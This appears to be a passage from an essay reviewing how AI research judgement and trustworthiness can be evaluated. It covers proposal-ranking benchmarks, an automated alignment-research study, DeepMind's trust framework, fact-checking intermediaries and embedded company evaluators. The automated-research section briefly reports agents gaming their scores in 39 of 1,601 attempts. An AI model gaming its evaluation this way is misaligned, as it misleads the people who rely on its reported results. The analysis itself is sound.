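The researchers did not agree much with one another either. Before the discussions and filtering, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This makes it hard to say what the models' scores measure.

If one proposal in each pair really is better, the researchers make independent mistakes, and any two of them agree 77% of the time, then each must be right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). Even a perfect judge would then match the test's answers only about 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of them would really be right about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, the models are still well behind the researchers.

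The researchers' mistakes are probably not independent, though. All ten came from one research centre and one fellowship programme, and they had presumably read many of the same papers. If they shared a mistaken enthusiasm for some technique, they would agree about it, and a model that identified the problem would lose points. Nguyen's difficulty arises here too, because only other researchers in the field can judge whether these researchers are experts.

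Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and discussion surely improved those scores. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and experiments might eventually settle those differences. In another 21%, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. Those cases may have no right answer, and a model's failure to match a researcher's preference may just reflect different priorities.

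The filtering also removed the close calls, where people choosing between good proposals would most want help. When Baig and colleagues counted only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement rose to 83%. Neither figure measures how often experts agree about proposals in general. A model that matched the researchers on this test could be useful for a first pass through a pile of applications, but the test would not show that it could choose between two close finalists.

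Another test compares AI systems' choices with published papers instead of experts' opinions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read the research literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with 2026 papers in the same fields. The agents were better at finding the topics people worked on than at turning those topics into the approaches people took.

Unusual ideas score badly on a test like this, even when they are good. To check whether the agents had spotted opportunities that people missed, the researchers asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI ideas that no human paper shared got the worst reviews. But the experts probably share their field's tastes, so their reviews are not an independent check on those tastes.

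### When researchers can measure success

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a scored research problem. The agents tried to reduce ten failures, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs, in small open models. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and reading one another's results. Every attempt was scored on a set of benchmarks, and the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check that the improvements were real. The best methods reduced all ten failures. Models trained with them did better than the untrained models on the hidden benchmarks, and the methods also worked on larger models.

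Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers who had published on these failures up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

The contest was uneven because the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But the agents could also succeed even if they were poor judges of which ideas were promising, because they could try many and keep whatever worked. A government choosing a 50-year policy or a society choosing a moral philosophy can't do that.

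Even in this study, people had to decide what the scores should measure. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities. But all ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The samples were too small to reliably detect drops of that size. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model, hoping for a lucky score.

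frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can give tasks with an easily checked number even to AI systems they do not trust. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some questions, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number at all. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Their results make people's choice of what to measure more important, since AI may soon improve whatever they pick within days.

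### Google DeepMind's framework

When no test can settle a claim, people can still check how a system arrived at it and who vouches for it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), a Google group mostly from Google DeepMind, propose that a trustworthy AI system needs competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour.

Competence means knowing a subject and being able to judge evidence about it. Tests of competence measure reliability, so they help least where there are no known answers. Marchal and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They say that if AI comes to know more than people in some area, evaluators will have to judge the quality of its reasoning instead of the accuracy of its answers. They suggest checking whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and internally consistent.

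Plausibility, testable predictions and consistency are weak protection against a mistaken philosophy. A persuasive mistake is plausible by definition, and a moral theory may make no predictions to test. Consistency rules out some bad theories, but the view that only happiness matters and the view that people must never break a promise can each be internally consistent.

Falsifiability means that a system should be able to show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would make its conclusion fail. This would be useful even for moral arguments. If a system shows that its case for a policy depends on people in 2150 mattering as much as people today, readers know which premise to argue about, even though they can't test it. Marchal and colleagues admit that current models' explanations may be plausible stories produced after the models have already reached their answers.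 They also cite evidence that merely being given an explanation can make people too confident.

Virtuous behaviour here means things like telling the truth and admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Evaluators can measure some of this where they know the answers, for instance by checking whether about 70% of the answers a system gives with 70% confidence are correct. They then have to hope that the system is equally honest about ethics, which is reasonable if it has been honest about many different subjects. But honesty is not enough here, because an honest adviser can be wrong.

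The framework also includes provenance systems, which keep signed records of which AI system produced a piece of content and who authorised it. These records let people know whom to hold responsible, and they show some of a claim's history. If they also had to include discarded drafts, a reader could tell whether an argument was a first attempt or had been chosen from a thousand drafts because it was the most persuasive.

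Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that accuracy alone never justifies relying on an AI system in high-stakes work. They think a system must also show its limits, let users inspect and challenge its answers, and take account of users' own knowledge. This seems too strict for a system that reads heart recordings, since a patient can have good reason to believe an accurate system that she cannot question. Their argument is more convincing for moral and policy advice, where a user has no accuracy figure to rely on and may know more than the system about what matters to her. Challenging an answer exposes reasoning, but it helps only if the user can tell a good reply from a bad one.

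### Fact-checkers and human intermediaries

People learn about most expert claims from journalists, teachers and others who pass them on. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* calls these sources knowledge intermediaries and argues that a society does better when they challenge one another than when it relies on a central AI system to identify misinformation.

The main argument is that the designers of a central fact-checker face a circular problem. They must know that it is reliable to know that the claims it flags are misinformation, but they can't know that it is reliable without already knowing that those claims are misinformation. They could ask experts, but then they would have to decide which experts to follow, and most questions on which expert opinion is permanently settled are not politically contested.

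The circle is less serious for claims that people can check in some other way. If a system flagged 1,000 predictions about next month's unemployment figures, its designers could wait a month and count its mistakes. But counting is not enough for the argument's central example, the phrase "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency has received about one report of a death for every 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths. The paper calls the phrase misleading because it assumes a much higher standard of safety than people apply to other things. That seems right, but it is partly a judgement about which risks are acceptable, so a central fact-checker would take a side on a question that no test settles.

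When intermediaries challenge each other in public, they expose their reasoning, because critics ask for it. Public disagreement also adds some accountability, since a journalist who keeps misleading people can lose her readers. But it does not measure reliability, and the most persuasive side can win without being right. It works less well if the journalists all consult the same chatbot first. The proposal allows AI to be one intermediary among many, which is a sensible role on moral and political questions, where a central authority's mistakes would be especially hard to notice.

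### Evaluators inside AI companies

No test can fully settle whether a new AI model is safe enough to release, and until recently outsiders also had to rely largely on what the developer chose to publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, much the same access as its own employees have. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

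These evaluators can measure reliability where tests exist, for example by repeating a company's experiments. For other claims, they mainly expose the company's reasoning. An evaluator who has seen the internal evidence can say whether it supports the company's conclusion and whether the company left out anything important. This also makes the company, though not the AI model, more accountable, because its staff know that someone outside may contradict them in public.

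Both companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. At OpenAI, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as details that would help someone break into their systems. But a reader can't tell from a redacted report whether the missing passage would have changed her mind, so she has to trust the evaluator's judgement. Evaluators could help by stating publicly whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Delaying a report does the most harm when the company releases the model in the meantime, because people then decide whether to rely on the model before they can read the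 criticism.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it evaluates. An evaluator that might lose access has a reason to be gentle, so a favourable report from one of these organisations will be better evidence once it has published a seriously critical report and kept its access.
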